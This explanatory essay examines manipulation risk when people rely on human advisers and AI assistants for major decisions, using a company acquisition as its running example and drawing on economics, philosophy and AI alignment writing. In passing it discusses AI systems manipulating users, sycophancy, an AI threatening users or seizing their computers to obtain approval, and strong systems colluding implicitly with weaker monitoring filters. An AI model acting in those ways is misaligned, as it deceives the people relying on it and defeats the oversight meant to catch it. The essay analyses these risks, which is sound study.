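# Manipulation Risk in Relying on Advisers and AI Assistants for Important Choices

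## What it means to depend on an adviser's judgement

An adviser is a person or system that helps someone else judge the options in a decision. Patients rely on doctors in this way, investors on brokers, and company boards on bankers, lawyers and consultants. The decision-maker still makes the choice and is responsible for it, but does only part of the judging. In recent years many people have begun to leave the rest to an AI assistant, a program that answers questions, gathers evidence and drafts recommendations on request. An adviser can also bias the decision, and a decision-maker who sought help because she could not judge the options alone will find it hard to notice.

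Suppose a chief executive is considering buying a competitor for $40 million. She knows her industry but has never bought a company. She asks an AI assistant to find the options, gather the evidence, build the valuation and draft the recommendation she will take to her board.

Some of the help she might want is with carrying out a choice she has already made. Once she has decided to buy the competitor, a lawyer can draw up the contract and an assistant can merge the two payrolls. If a clause is missing or an employee goes unpaid, they have failed by a standard she held before they started. Help with evaluation shapes the standard itself. If she asks the assistant what the competitor is worth, she will use the answer to judge the price, the alternatives and, later, the assistant's own recommendation. If the valuation is $10 million too high, both the advice to buy and the assistant that gave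 it will look sound to her. The two kinds of help overlap somewhat, since whoever carries out a choice usually also reports on how it went, and that report is help with evaluation.

People accept this dependence mostly because the alternative is worse: without help she would be guessing at the value of a company she does not understand. A more exact version of the reason comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want of them. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in that field, described a hypothetical agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent acts only where an action looks good both to it and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two abilities caps the quality of its decisions. At chess it would play the moves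 that the overseer thinks strong, and a brilliant move that the overseer could not follow would go unplayed. The chief executive gains little from a cleverer assistant once she is the weaker party. What raises the cap is help with judging. (She can always approve a plan she does not follow because the assistant has been right before, but then she is rating the assistant and no longer the plan.)

Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a page from Christiano's writings, compares two definitions of a good action. Under the first, an action is good to the extent that I would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The second replaces the explanation with "an extensive and idealized process of reflection". Christiano finds idealised reflection useful as a concept but explanation far easier to act on; a chief executive, for example,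 can read a memo by Friday but cannot reflect without limit.

The two definitions can lead to different verdicts because somebody has to write the explanation. Christiano imagines AI systems whose training rewards compelling explanations, so the judge must tell good actions from bad ones using texts selected for being convincing, without relying on the writer's honesty or goodwill. He thinks the explanations would need to teach the unfamiliar concepts they rest on and cover rival options and contrary evidence as well as the case in favour. He leaves open whether this can work even in principle, and proposes to find out using human experts who do not care about the layperson they advise. A persuasive memo might win approval for a bad purchase, or an assistant might reach a correct conclusion that it cannot justify to anyone less able.

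Many people already bring important matters to AI assistants. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, sampled from its consumer service in April and May 2026. A language model graded each task by how reversible it was, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. Of the conversations it could assess, 56% were at least "consequential", meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or carried a high internal cost, and this includes the 12% that were "high-stakes". Another 34% of conversations contained no actionable task. The paper's wording suggests that the other percentages exclude these, in which case about 37% of all conversations were at least consequential. Anthropic (2026) gives the result more loosely, as over half of Claude conversations.

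The grades call for some caution because, for privacy reasons, the researchers never saw the conversations. They had tested each labelling instruction on ten conversations from a public dataset, rewriting it until the model agreed with them on all ten, which is a weak check. The grades also cover every kind of task, including drafting a contract as well as asking whether to sign one. The category closest to the chief executive's case is legal and financial guidance, where about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

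Shao and colleagues also found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. People can direct the work and still depend on the assistant's judgement, so this finding is only partly reassuring. The chief executive sets the task, asks follow-up questions and edits the draft, but she takes the valuation from the assistant. A less prominent result is more relevant to dependence. Users mainly reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but in only 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanation rose from 11% to 21%. So when an error would do the most harm, more people were judging the answer with the help of an explanation from the assistant that had produced it.

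### Steering and manipulation

Steering means moving a decision-maker towards an option by anything other than its merits. If the assistant shows the chief executive that the competitor owns a patent she needs, it has influenced her without steering her. If it puts the patent in the first line and a pending lawsuit in an appendix, and that order changes her mind, it has steered her. Manipulation is a narrower category, steering that bypasses her judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about how to make that definition precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers theories of manipulation as bypassed reason, as trickery and as pressure, and the view that no definition can capture it.

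According to one influential account, manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems, defining manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they cannot see. But most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are impossible to miss.

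Other accounts start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising does in the popular imagination. Hardly anything an adviser does would qualify, since people think about advice. Widening the definition to any non-rational influence would also count graphic smoking warnings and a smart suit at a job interview as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more promising revision by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, in which manipulation works through a person's reasoning and intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. A slanted valuation fits that description well, because it influences her only if she reasons from it.

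In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude rather than by whether the target notices it. He argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride would stop being manipulation once the buyer saw through it, even though the salesman had done exactly the same thing. On Klenk's definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method shows that person any reasons for doing so. He may sincerely believe that such reasons exist, but he would have used the method anyway. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care.

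These accounts differ widely, as a case from medicine shows. A surgeon thinks an operation is in her patient's interest. She tells him that it has a 90% survival rate, because some evidence suggests that patients agree less often when they hear of a 10% fatality rate.

- If manipulation is hidden influence, she manipulates him as long as he does not notice what the wording does. Should he know about framing effects and spot this one, she does not.
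- If manipulation literally bypasses deliberation, she does not manipulate him, since he is weighing a true figure.
- On Klenk's account it depends on why she chose the words. If she chose them because they win consent, whether or not they help him see the case for surgery, she manipulates him, however kind her motives. If she thought them the clearest way to state the risk, she does not.

Defenders of such framing reply that an adviser has to state the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a packed subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse his. Similarly, an AI assistant's memo has to open with something, but that does not excuse whoever deliberately chooses the opening. The remedy also depends on how manipulation is defined. If the wrong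 lies in concealment, disclosure fixes it, but on Klenk's view an adviser can disclose the method and still manipulate.

This vocabulary of aims and motives was made for people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what would have to be true of a machine for it to manipulate someone, and they break manipulation into four features.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One can look for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the person's beliefs or behaviour. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

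In this usage, a system has *intent* if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include a harmful move that a system made once, by chance, while exploring.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is unclear whether she must be unaware that a system is operating at all, how it reaches its outputs, or how its developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues lean towards treating covertness as a requirement for manipulation, a view that conflicts with Klenk's.

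Judging *harm* requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. That baseline is hard to establish because people also change their minds without being manipulated, often for the better. Deciding which changes count as damage is a value judgement.

### Accidental and deliberate steering

Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers wanting it. They point to two likely routes: imitation of manipulative passages in human writing, and training on human approval, which may favour an authoritative tone even where the content is wrong. Much of what could mislead the chief executive is accidental steering, which no one chose, such as a bias acquired in training or an adviser's sincere but mistaken belief. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy,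 is one example. Deliberate steering serves an aim of the adviser, its owner or an outsider. If a system planned its influence on her against its developers' wishes, that steering would be deliberate, because the aim would be the system's own.

Klenk's definition of manipulation requires somebody or something to aim at the result, so it excludes accidental steering. The company loses just as much in either case. An inflated growth forecast looks the same whether it came from optimistic training data or from a bank that earns a fee when deals close.

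### Five points where steering can enter

The assistant's influence on the purchase of the competitor begins with how it interprets the chief executive's question. She may ask whether the competitor is worth $40 million or what the best use of $40 million would be. The same facts can support a yes to the first question and a different purchase in answer to the second. If the assistant answers one when she meant the other, without telling her, it has changed the conclusion before gathering any evidence.

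The assistant also selects *the options*. If it lists a purchase, a partnership and doing nothing, it may leave out building the same product in-house, and she may then never consider it. *The evidence* can be one-sided even when every item is true, for instance if the assistant searches hard for signs of the competitor's growth and only briefly for customers who left.

*The weighing* is where small assumptions turn into large sums. A simple valuation divides next year's cash flow by the gap between the yearly return that the buyer requires and the rate at which she expects the cash flow to grow forever:

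value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose that the competitor will generate $3 million next year and that she requires a return of 10%. If growth is 2%, the company is worth $3 million ÷ 0.08, or $37.5 million, and she should refuse. If growth is 3%, it is worth $3 million ÷ 0.07, or about $42.9 million, and the purchase looks like a bargain. Her decision therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in a forecast that nobody can verify at the time.

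Finally, the adviser chooses *the wording*. The adviser can report that nine in ten customers stayed after similar mergers or that one in ten left, much as the surgeon chose between survival and fatality rates. A sceptical board member can rephrase what is on the page, but a director who checks every figure in the valuation may still not think to ask about an option missing from the list.

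## How dependence creates the exposure

Advice can mislead a decision-maker even when no estimate in it leans to either side. Suppose the AI assistant finds 100 companies that the chief executive could buy for $40 million each, and values all of them. None of the valuations is exactly right:

apparent value = true value + evaluation error

Evaluation error is the gap between how good an option looks to her and how good it is. If she buys the company that looks best, she is choosing partly for true value and partly for error, because a large error in a company's favour also puts it at the top of her list.

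### Choosing the best-looking option

We can calculate the size of the effect if we assume that the companies' true values average $40 million, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $5 million. We also assume that the errors average zero, have the same standard deviation, and are independent of the true values, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

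1. Independent spreads add as squares, so the apparent values have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about $7.1 million.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top company therefore looks about $17.7 million better than average, at nearly $58 million.
3. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each supplies half of the lead. The top company is really worth about $49 million.

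She has overvalued it by about $9 million, or 1.8 times the original standard deviation of $5 million. Nobody intended this, and the assistant valued every company without bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and suggested that it may help explain why decision-makers are sceptical of the analyses they receive.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because the decision-maker then picks the best one more often. But it shrinks slowly, and more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When three options have equal value, the chosen one is expected to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall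 is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

The chief executive still does well from her list of 100. She pays $40 million for a company worth about $49 million, though she gains less than she expected. She does much worse if the assistant is choosing among ways to describe a single company. Suppose a competitor is worth $37.5 million, and the assistant drafts 100 versions of the memo, each of which makes the company look better or worse by a random amount with a standard deviation of $5 million. The assistant shows her the most convincing version. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 × $5 million, or $12.5 million, so the company looks worth $50 million. She pays $40 million expecting to gain $10 million, but loses $2.5 million.

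| Number to choose from | Average overrating of the best-looking company | Average overrating from the most convincing memo about one company |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 10 | $5.4 million | $7.7 million |
| 100 | $8.9 million | $12.5 million |
| 1,000 | $11.5 million | $16.2 million |

The right-hand column probably overstates the danger somewhat, because drafts by one writer share facts and mistakes. If half the variance in error is common to all the drafts, choosing among 100 of them adds about $8.9 million instead of $12.5 million. But producing and choosing among drafts this way doesn't require bad intent. A conscientious analyst does the same thing on a small scale when she rewrites a memo until her colleagues find it convincing, and so does a training process that strengthens whatever users approve of.

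*The optimizer's curse* proposes adjusting estimates by Bayesian methods, which here means pulling each one towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. With equal spreads, the chief executive should halve the top company's lead, which gives her the right answer on average. The same correction is too weak against the hand-picked memo. She would halve the competitor's apparent lead of $10 million, conclude that it is worth $45 million, and still buy it. To correct the estimate properly, she would have to know about the 99 drafts she never saw.

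### Advice from someone with a stake

An adviser who cares about the outcome creates a further difficulty. Economists study this as cheap talk, meaning advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot verify at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser who knows something and a decision-maker who has to act on what he tells her. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

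Suppose the chief executive is deciding how much to bid for the competitor, which is equally likely to be worth any amount from $30 million to $50 million. Her banker knows the value. She wants to bid exactly that amount, but he wants her to bid $1 million more because his fee rises with the price. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual bid and the bid they wanted. His bias, b, is $1 million divided by the $20 million range, or 0.05.

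Suppose an adviser wants a bidder to offer $1 million more than an asset is worth. If she believed exact figures, he would add $1 million to the true value. She would expect this and subtract $1 million, so he would add $2 million, and so on. A vaguer statement can still be credible. If he tells her only that the value lies in a certain range, she bids the midpoint. To exaggerate, he would have to name the next range up, which might push her bid higher than even he wants.

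The ranges have to be of particular sizes for this to hold. At the border between two ranges, the banker must be indifferent between the two bids, so the bid he wants there (the border plus b) lies halfway between the two midpoints. For ranges of lengths L₁ and L₂, this gives (L₂ − L₁) ÷ 4 = b, so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and their lengths sum to 1, then:

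length of the lowest range = 1/N − 2b(N − 1)

That length must be positive, so b must be smaller than 1 ÷ [2N(N − 1)]. Two distinguishable messages are possible only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. Jain and Roy (2026) use the same thresholds in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*.

A bias of 0.05 falls between 1/24 and 1/12, so the banker has at most three credible messages. He can tell her that the value is between $30 million and $32.7 million, between $32.7 million and $39.3 million, or between $39.3 million and $50 million. At a bias of 0.25, where he wants her to overbid by $5 million, he has no credible message, so she bids $40 million whatever he tells her.

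With three messages, her typical error (the root mean square) is $2.5 million, although she and the banker disagree by only $1 million. The banker does not profit either, because her bids are right on average and he does not get his extra million. The vagueness hurts him as it does her. Wolitzky (2024) points out in lecture notes on the model (*Lecture 4*) that both sides prefer the more informative equilibria.

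If she does not know about the fee, she takes his figure at face value and overbids by $1 million every time. In this model, she still loses less than she would by being suspicious, because suspicion deprives her of some of his information. Trust becomes worse than suspicion once his bias passes about $5.8 million, her typical error with no advice at all, and from there her losses grow with the bias.

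Matters are worse when the question is simply whether to buy and the banker earns his fee only if she does. He then wants a yes whatever the facts, and Wolitzky notes that no informative equilibrium exists in such a game. The same banker may still be useful on a different question. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods, who earns the same from either, can credibly report which one is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. A banker who would earn the same fee on two rival purchases can likewise be believed when he ranks them, though not when he recommends buying one. (With several advisers whose interests differ, more of the truth may come out.)

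An adviser's bias can also change with the news. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, publishing a complete demand study would let her send five distinguishable messages after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news. The head of the division that would absorb the competitor might be in a similar position, and least credible when the market looks best. They suggest, among other things, that headquarters keep the raw data and publish a coarser report, since the manager's incentives depend only on what she sees.

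Language models do not, so far, behave like the banker. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models his role. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent a short message to a listener. Instead of retreating into ranges, the models mostly stated the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. (The pooled results leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

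An exaggeration that regular is harmless to a listener who knows its size, because she can subtract it. The listener in this benchmark was a statistical procedure that had learned the size of the exaggeration from cases with known answers, but the chief executive has no such cases for a company purchase. The models can also be strategically vague. When told how many ranges the equilibrium contained, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

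### Choosing what to investigate

The banker could report anything he liked. Suppose instead that an adviser must report every result truthfully but can choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that he can still strongly influence a fully rational listener. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the numbers apply directly to the purchase.

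Before any investigation, the chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that the competitor is a good purchase. She will buy if that chance reaches 50%. Without advice she does not buy, and after a perfect investigation she would buy 30% of the time. The adviser, who wants her to buy, looks for a test that every good company passes and that three in seven bad ones pass too. Revenue growth last year might be such a test. Of 100 companies like this one:

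| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good companies | 30 | 0 |
| 70 bad companies | 30 | 40 |

A favourable result comes up 60 times in 100, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the companies behind those results are good, so the chance that this one is good rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.6, exactly 50%, and she buys. The adviser has doubled the rate of approval from 30% to 60% without a false statement. He cannot do better, because at least half of the companies she approves must be good and there are only 30 good ones. (If she needed slightly more than even odds, say 51%, he would settle for about 59%.)

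The calculation already assumes that she knows how the adviser designed the test and why, so this knowledge doesn't change the result. On average, she gains nothing from the investigation. Without advice, she turns down all 100 companies and is right about 70 of them. With the adviser's test, she is right about the 30 good companies she buys and the 40 bad ones she rejects, again 70 in total. His unfavourable reports are completely reliable, since no good company fails the test, but only half of his favourable reports are about good companies.

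A stricter standard would help her. If she insisted on a 75% chance, the adviser would need a test that only 10 of the 70 bad companies pass, and she would be right about 90 companies in 100. She would have to set the standard before he chose the test and keep to it, even when a company with a 60% chance looked worth buying.

In the model, the adviser can devise any test he likes, with any error rates, but he must report the result fully and truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow state this reporting assumption openly, and Wolitzky cautions that it is often inappropriate. Real advisers can bury a bad result. But if an adviser who wants a yes in every case were free to lie, he would always report a favourable result, so a chief executive who understood his position would ignore him and never buy. The duty to report truthfully makes his selective investigation persuasive. That duty protects her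 from falsely reported results, but does little to protect her from an adviser who also chooses the tests.

An AI assistant can produce the same pattern without any aim of its own if it habitually searches harder for signs of growth than for signs of departing customers. Its favourable reports will then be about as weak as the adviser's. The difference is that the chief executive will probably not know about the habit, so she may treat a favourable report as strong evidence when it barely justifies the purchase.

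### Missing feedback

A decision-maker with a long enough record of past advice could correct for much of this. She could measure how far the banker usually exaggerates, or how often companies with favourable reports turn out badly. But she has hardly any such record for large choices.

Suppose that half the purchases one adviser recommends turn out well, as in the example above, and that a better adviser would succeed 70% of the time. The chief executive would need the results of about 37 purchases to have an 80% chance of recognising the better adviser and no more than a 5% chance of mistaking the poor one for a good one. At one purchase every two years, that takes more than 70 years, and the developer will have replaced the AI assistant many times before then.

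The results she does collect are one-sided, because she sees how the companies she bought turned out but rarely how the ones she turned down would have done. If an overly cautious adviser approves three of the 30 good companies and none of the bad ones, and all three purchases succeed, his record looks perfect because it omits the 27 good purchases she missed. It is therefore harder to detect an adviser steering her away from an option than towards one. Even a successful purchase does not show that the advice was right, since building the same product in-house might have earned more.

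Outcomes also come late and depend on more than the advice. If profits fall two years after the merger, the valuation may have been wrong, or the economy may have weakened. She will probably ask an adviser which it was, possibly the same assistant that recommended the purchase.

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a proposal for training AI systems on human approval, Christiano distinguishes tasks by whether direct feedback is available. When it is, a person can let the system do the task and score the result. Explanations become a real challenge when she may be unable to tell whether the system succeeded, or when the task takes a very long time. Buying a company has both features, so the chief executive has to judge the explanation instead of the result.

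### Whether an equally capable defender can keep up

One response is to give the decision-maker her own AI assistant to examine the advice she receives. Christiano has defended this idea in an exchange with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment. Christiano had imagined automated systems that read his messages before he does and tell him their intended effect. Wei Dai asked what such a system could do if an attacker instructed an AI to befriend Christiano, over years if necessary, and win him over to some ideology through messages that each look like ordinary conversation.

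Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The argument is clearest for an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one he expects to work best. He has to predict the message's effect to choose it, and a defender who is equally good at prediction can foresee the same effect. In the running example, if the assistant can predict which of 100 memos will make the competitor look worth $50 million, an equally able assistant on the chief executive's side should be able to do the same and warn her.

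He also gives a more formal version, in which her assistant is trying to estimate the verdict she would reach after ideal deliberation. It observes the verdict she reaches after reading the memo and treats that as evidence. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent the memo, the memo cannot move the estimate in any direction the attacker could predict, because the assistant would have predicted the same movement and allowed for it by giving her verdict less weight.

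This result depends on the defender matching the attacker in knowledge as well as ability. Christiano has suggested training the system that makes plans and the one that evaluates them on the same data, as parts of one model. That would help with ability, but the defender still wouldn't see the 99 rejected drafts. He accepts that a defender who sees only the chosen message may be able to tell that it favours a conclusion, but not whether someone selected it for that purpose or good reasoning leads there. He expects the defender to notice after a few messages, when the errors keep pushing the same way. That is plausible in a long correspondence, but a chief executive with one memo about one purchase has no other messages to compare it with.

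He also concedes that the argument becomes fuzzier if one cannot tell deliberation from manipulation. But he still thinks that knowing how to manipulate a reasoning process is roughly the same skill as recognising that someone is manipulating it.

Wei Dai worries about an attack that imitates a normal conversation about philosophy, or about what one ought to do, while an AI optimises it to produce a particular conclusion. The conversation may well plant a false philosophical claim whose error neither the target nor the target's assistant can detect. He assumes that people can misjudge new kinds of argument, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy. If so, a defender as clever as the attacker does not help much, since both lack a standard for identifying the conclusion as a mistake.

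He also sees a danger in the defence itself. A filter might model what an honest person would naturally say and flag anything else. But people change their minds, sometimes in surprising directions, and the filter would determine which changes count as natural. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the early models were poor, people might be unable to improve them together, since each would have reason to suspect that the others' suggestions were attacks. Christiano answered that he would rather have a defender look at the effects of a message than guess at the sender's motives. This avoids that filter but still requires some view of which effects are bad.

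He acknowledges limits to his own proposal. *Concrete approval-directed agents* separates recoverable attacks, such as a deception that another AI system can rebut, from unrecoverable ones, such as threatening the user or taking over her computer to register approval before anyone can object. He had earlier recommended passing each system's output through a slightly less intelligent filter, but he withdrew the recommendation because the stronger systems might communicate with the filter implicitly, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He says it is unclear how well the scheme would work once AI systems are significantly more intelligent than their users.

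Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, puts more weight on the benefits. He argues that trustworthy AI advice could greatly improve the decisions of governments and individuals, and that leaders with such advice might have handled the Covid-19 pandemic far more successfully. In the persuasion example, the chief executive is right about 70 companies in 100 with no adviser or with a slanted one, and would be right about all 100 with an adviser who investigated fully and reported honestly. Refusing all help because some of it is slanted would give up that improvement.

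Shulman's case assumes that the advice is trustworthy and that decision-makers can tell that it is. These are large assumptions, though they are easier to meet for some questions than others. A company can soon check an assistant's forecasts of next quarter's sales against actual sales, and a good record on them is some reason to believe its forecast for the year after. That record is a weaker reason to believe the assistant's view of what the company ought to value, because no later event will show that view to be right or wrong.

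A second assistant of equal ability, with access to the same accounts, can check most of the valuation of the competitor. It can compare the competitor's growth forecast with its past sales and look for the customers who left. Christiano's argument applies fairly well to the valuation, but much less to whether the company should put growth ahead of the jobs that the merger would cut. If an assistant offers the chief executive a novel and persuasive argument on that question, a second assistant may find it just as persuasive, and neither she nor the assistants could tell whether it had improved or corrupted her judgement.

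## What executives and their expert advisers show

Chief executives and heads of government relied on advisers who knew more than they did long before AI assistants existed. When a chief executive is considering buying a competitor, a finance director who has spent a month on its accounts knows things about it that she will never have time to learn. If she signs the purchase agreement because he told her to, he has largely made the decision. Economists have modelled this arrangement, and field researchers have measured how well advisers serve clients who cannot check their work.

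### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects, and the boss can always overrule the subordinate. If the boss has learned the facts, she picks the project that suits her best. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because some projects are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse. He then has real authority, though she still has the right to decide.

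The executive is sensible to approve the project her subordinate recommends. He may favour it because it helps his career or saves him work, but in the model it also does her some good. She loses the difference between what his favourite project is worth to her and what her own favourite would have been worth.

She could recover some of that loss by investigating more, but then he would investigate less, because his work only matters when she does not overrule him. Suppose the best purchase available would gain the company $10 million, and the finance director's favourite would gain it $6 million on average. Let E be the chance that the chief executive learns the facts herself and e the chance that he does. Leaving out the cost of her time:

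expected gain = E × $10 million + (1 − E) × e × $6 million

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that e equals 1 − E, so that his effort is proportional to the chance that his recommendation will count. If she never investigates, he always does, and the company gains $6 million. If she learns the facts one time in five, the expected gain drops to about $5.8 million, because the loss from his reduced effort outweighs the benefit of what she learns. If she learns them half the time, it rises to $6.5 million. With these numbers, her investigating raises the expected gain above $6 million only if she learns the facts more than a third of the time.

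Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. A boss who is too busy to interfere gives her subordinates a reason to find things out, though she also endorses more projects she would have rejected with more time. Urgent decisions have a similar effect, and so does a rule that several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene.

A boss can't sensibly approve proposals blindly if her subordinate might favour a project that would lose her money. But even if she is uninformed, she can refuse to sign until he shows that his project would not lose her money. This works when the evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once he produces it, as she could with a signed customer contract but not with a growth forecast.

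### Choosing from someone else's list

In this model, an informed boss knows what every project would bring, but a real executive usually chooses from a list that somebody else has drawn up. A joke usually attributed to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, describes a memo that gives a president three choices: nuclear war, surrender and present policy. The president can reject the first two for excellent reasons and feel that he has made a decision. The options in a real memo would be less absurd. The chief executive's might be an $80 million bid for the market leader, the $40 million purchase, and doing nothing while the competitor takes her customers. All the figures could be correct, but she can overrule the recommendation only in favour of an option she is aware of.

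The problem also arises in governments when officials settle their disagreements before the leader hears of them. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1971 that high-ranking officials had regularly kept an opposing view of the Vietnam War out of their conversations with the White House. Kissinger and the staff of the National Security Council had decided to drop the usual compromise formula and show the president where his officials disagreed. Kissinger split the Vietnam study into a list of options and a list of specific questions about the progress of the war. This was a step towards what scholars call multiple advocacy, in which rival advisers each argue a case before the leader.

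The questions were probably as useful as the options. If two departments give different answers about the progress of the war, the president learns that they disagree on the facts, which a list of policies could easily hide. But someone still had to write the questions and the options. *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*, a collection of official documents, opens with Kissinger's memo to Nixon of 27 December 1968, which sets out his ideas for organising both the council and his own staff. Kissinger offered to open up the president's choices, but he was also proposing how advice would reach the president.

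### Boards that depend on management

The chief executive has the same advantage over her board that the finance director has over her. Aghion and Tirole describe a chain of such relationships, in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The problem is worse when directors wait for the documents before getting involved, because by then they usually have to approve the annual report, much as outside examiners who wait for a finished thesis usually have to accept it.

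Directors can ask management to help with their investigation, but management may not want to. Aghion and Tirole work out when a subordinate gains from helping his superior learn the facts. Suppose the board's favourite project would give the managers 40% of the benefit they would get from their own favourite. If the board learns the facts, it chooses its favourite and the managers get that 40%. If it does not, the managers get the full benefit of their own favourite, provided they have learned enough to propose it. With a 70% chance of having learned enough, they expect 70% from an uninformed board and 40% from an informed one, so they keep quiet. They would share what they knew if that chance were below 40%, or if their interests were close enough to the board's.

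Managers can gain from withholding information because the board can overrule them. In the basic model, if the board could not overrule them, managers would always gain from a well-informed board, because it could suggest a project when they had found none but could not block one they had found. A board that gave up its veto to get managers' information would lose control of the choice.

In the purchase of the competitor, the chief executive is both a decision-maker and an adviser. Her board relies on her memo, and she relies on the AI assistant that drafted it. If she approves the draft because the assistant knows the accounts better than she does, and the directors approve it because she knows the business better than they do, the minutes will record two approvals, but the assistant will have real authority over a $40 million purchase without anyone having intended it.

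### Financial advisers who follow their own advice

Field studies can show how often advisers recommend the wrong thing, but it is harder to find out why. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the United States with different portfolios. Some portfolios contained a mistake that suited the advisers' financial interests, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others conflicted with those interests, such as a portfolio of index funds, which copy a whole market and charge very low fees.

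The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments. They did this even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio, so the advice is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to fix a bad one.

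The advisers may have wanted the fees, but an adviser who sincerely thought that active funds do better would have given the same advice. How advisers invest their own money can help distinguish these explanations. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses trading records from two large Canadian financial firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The records include personal accounts for the vast majority of the advisers.

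The advisers invested much as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, held too few different investments and preferred expensive active funds. The funds they held charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds. After fees and adjusting for risk, both groups fell short of comparable passive investments by about 3 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that shortfall costs an investor more than 40% of what she would otherwise have had.

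Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers influence what their clients buy. To test whether like-minded clients and advisers had just found each other, they followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired. Clients also tended to buy particular funds when their own adviser bought them, but rarely when other advisers did.

In a 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the more cynical explanation that advisers held bad funds as a sales tactic, so they could tell clients they owned the same ones. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them. Advisers kept buying expensive active funds after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade. The average adviser would also have earned more by copying his clients, so the tactic would have cost him money.

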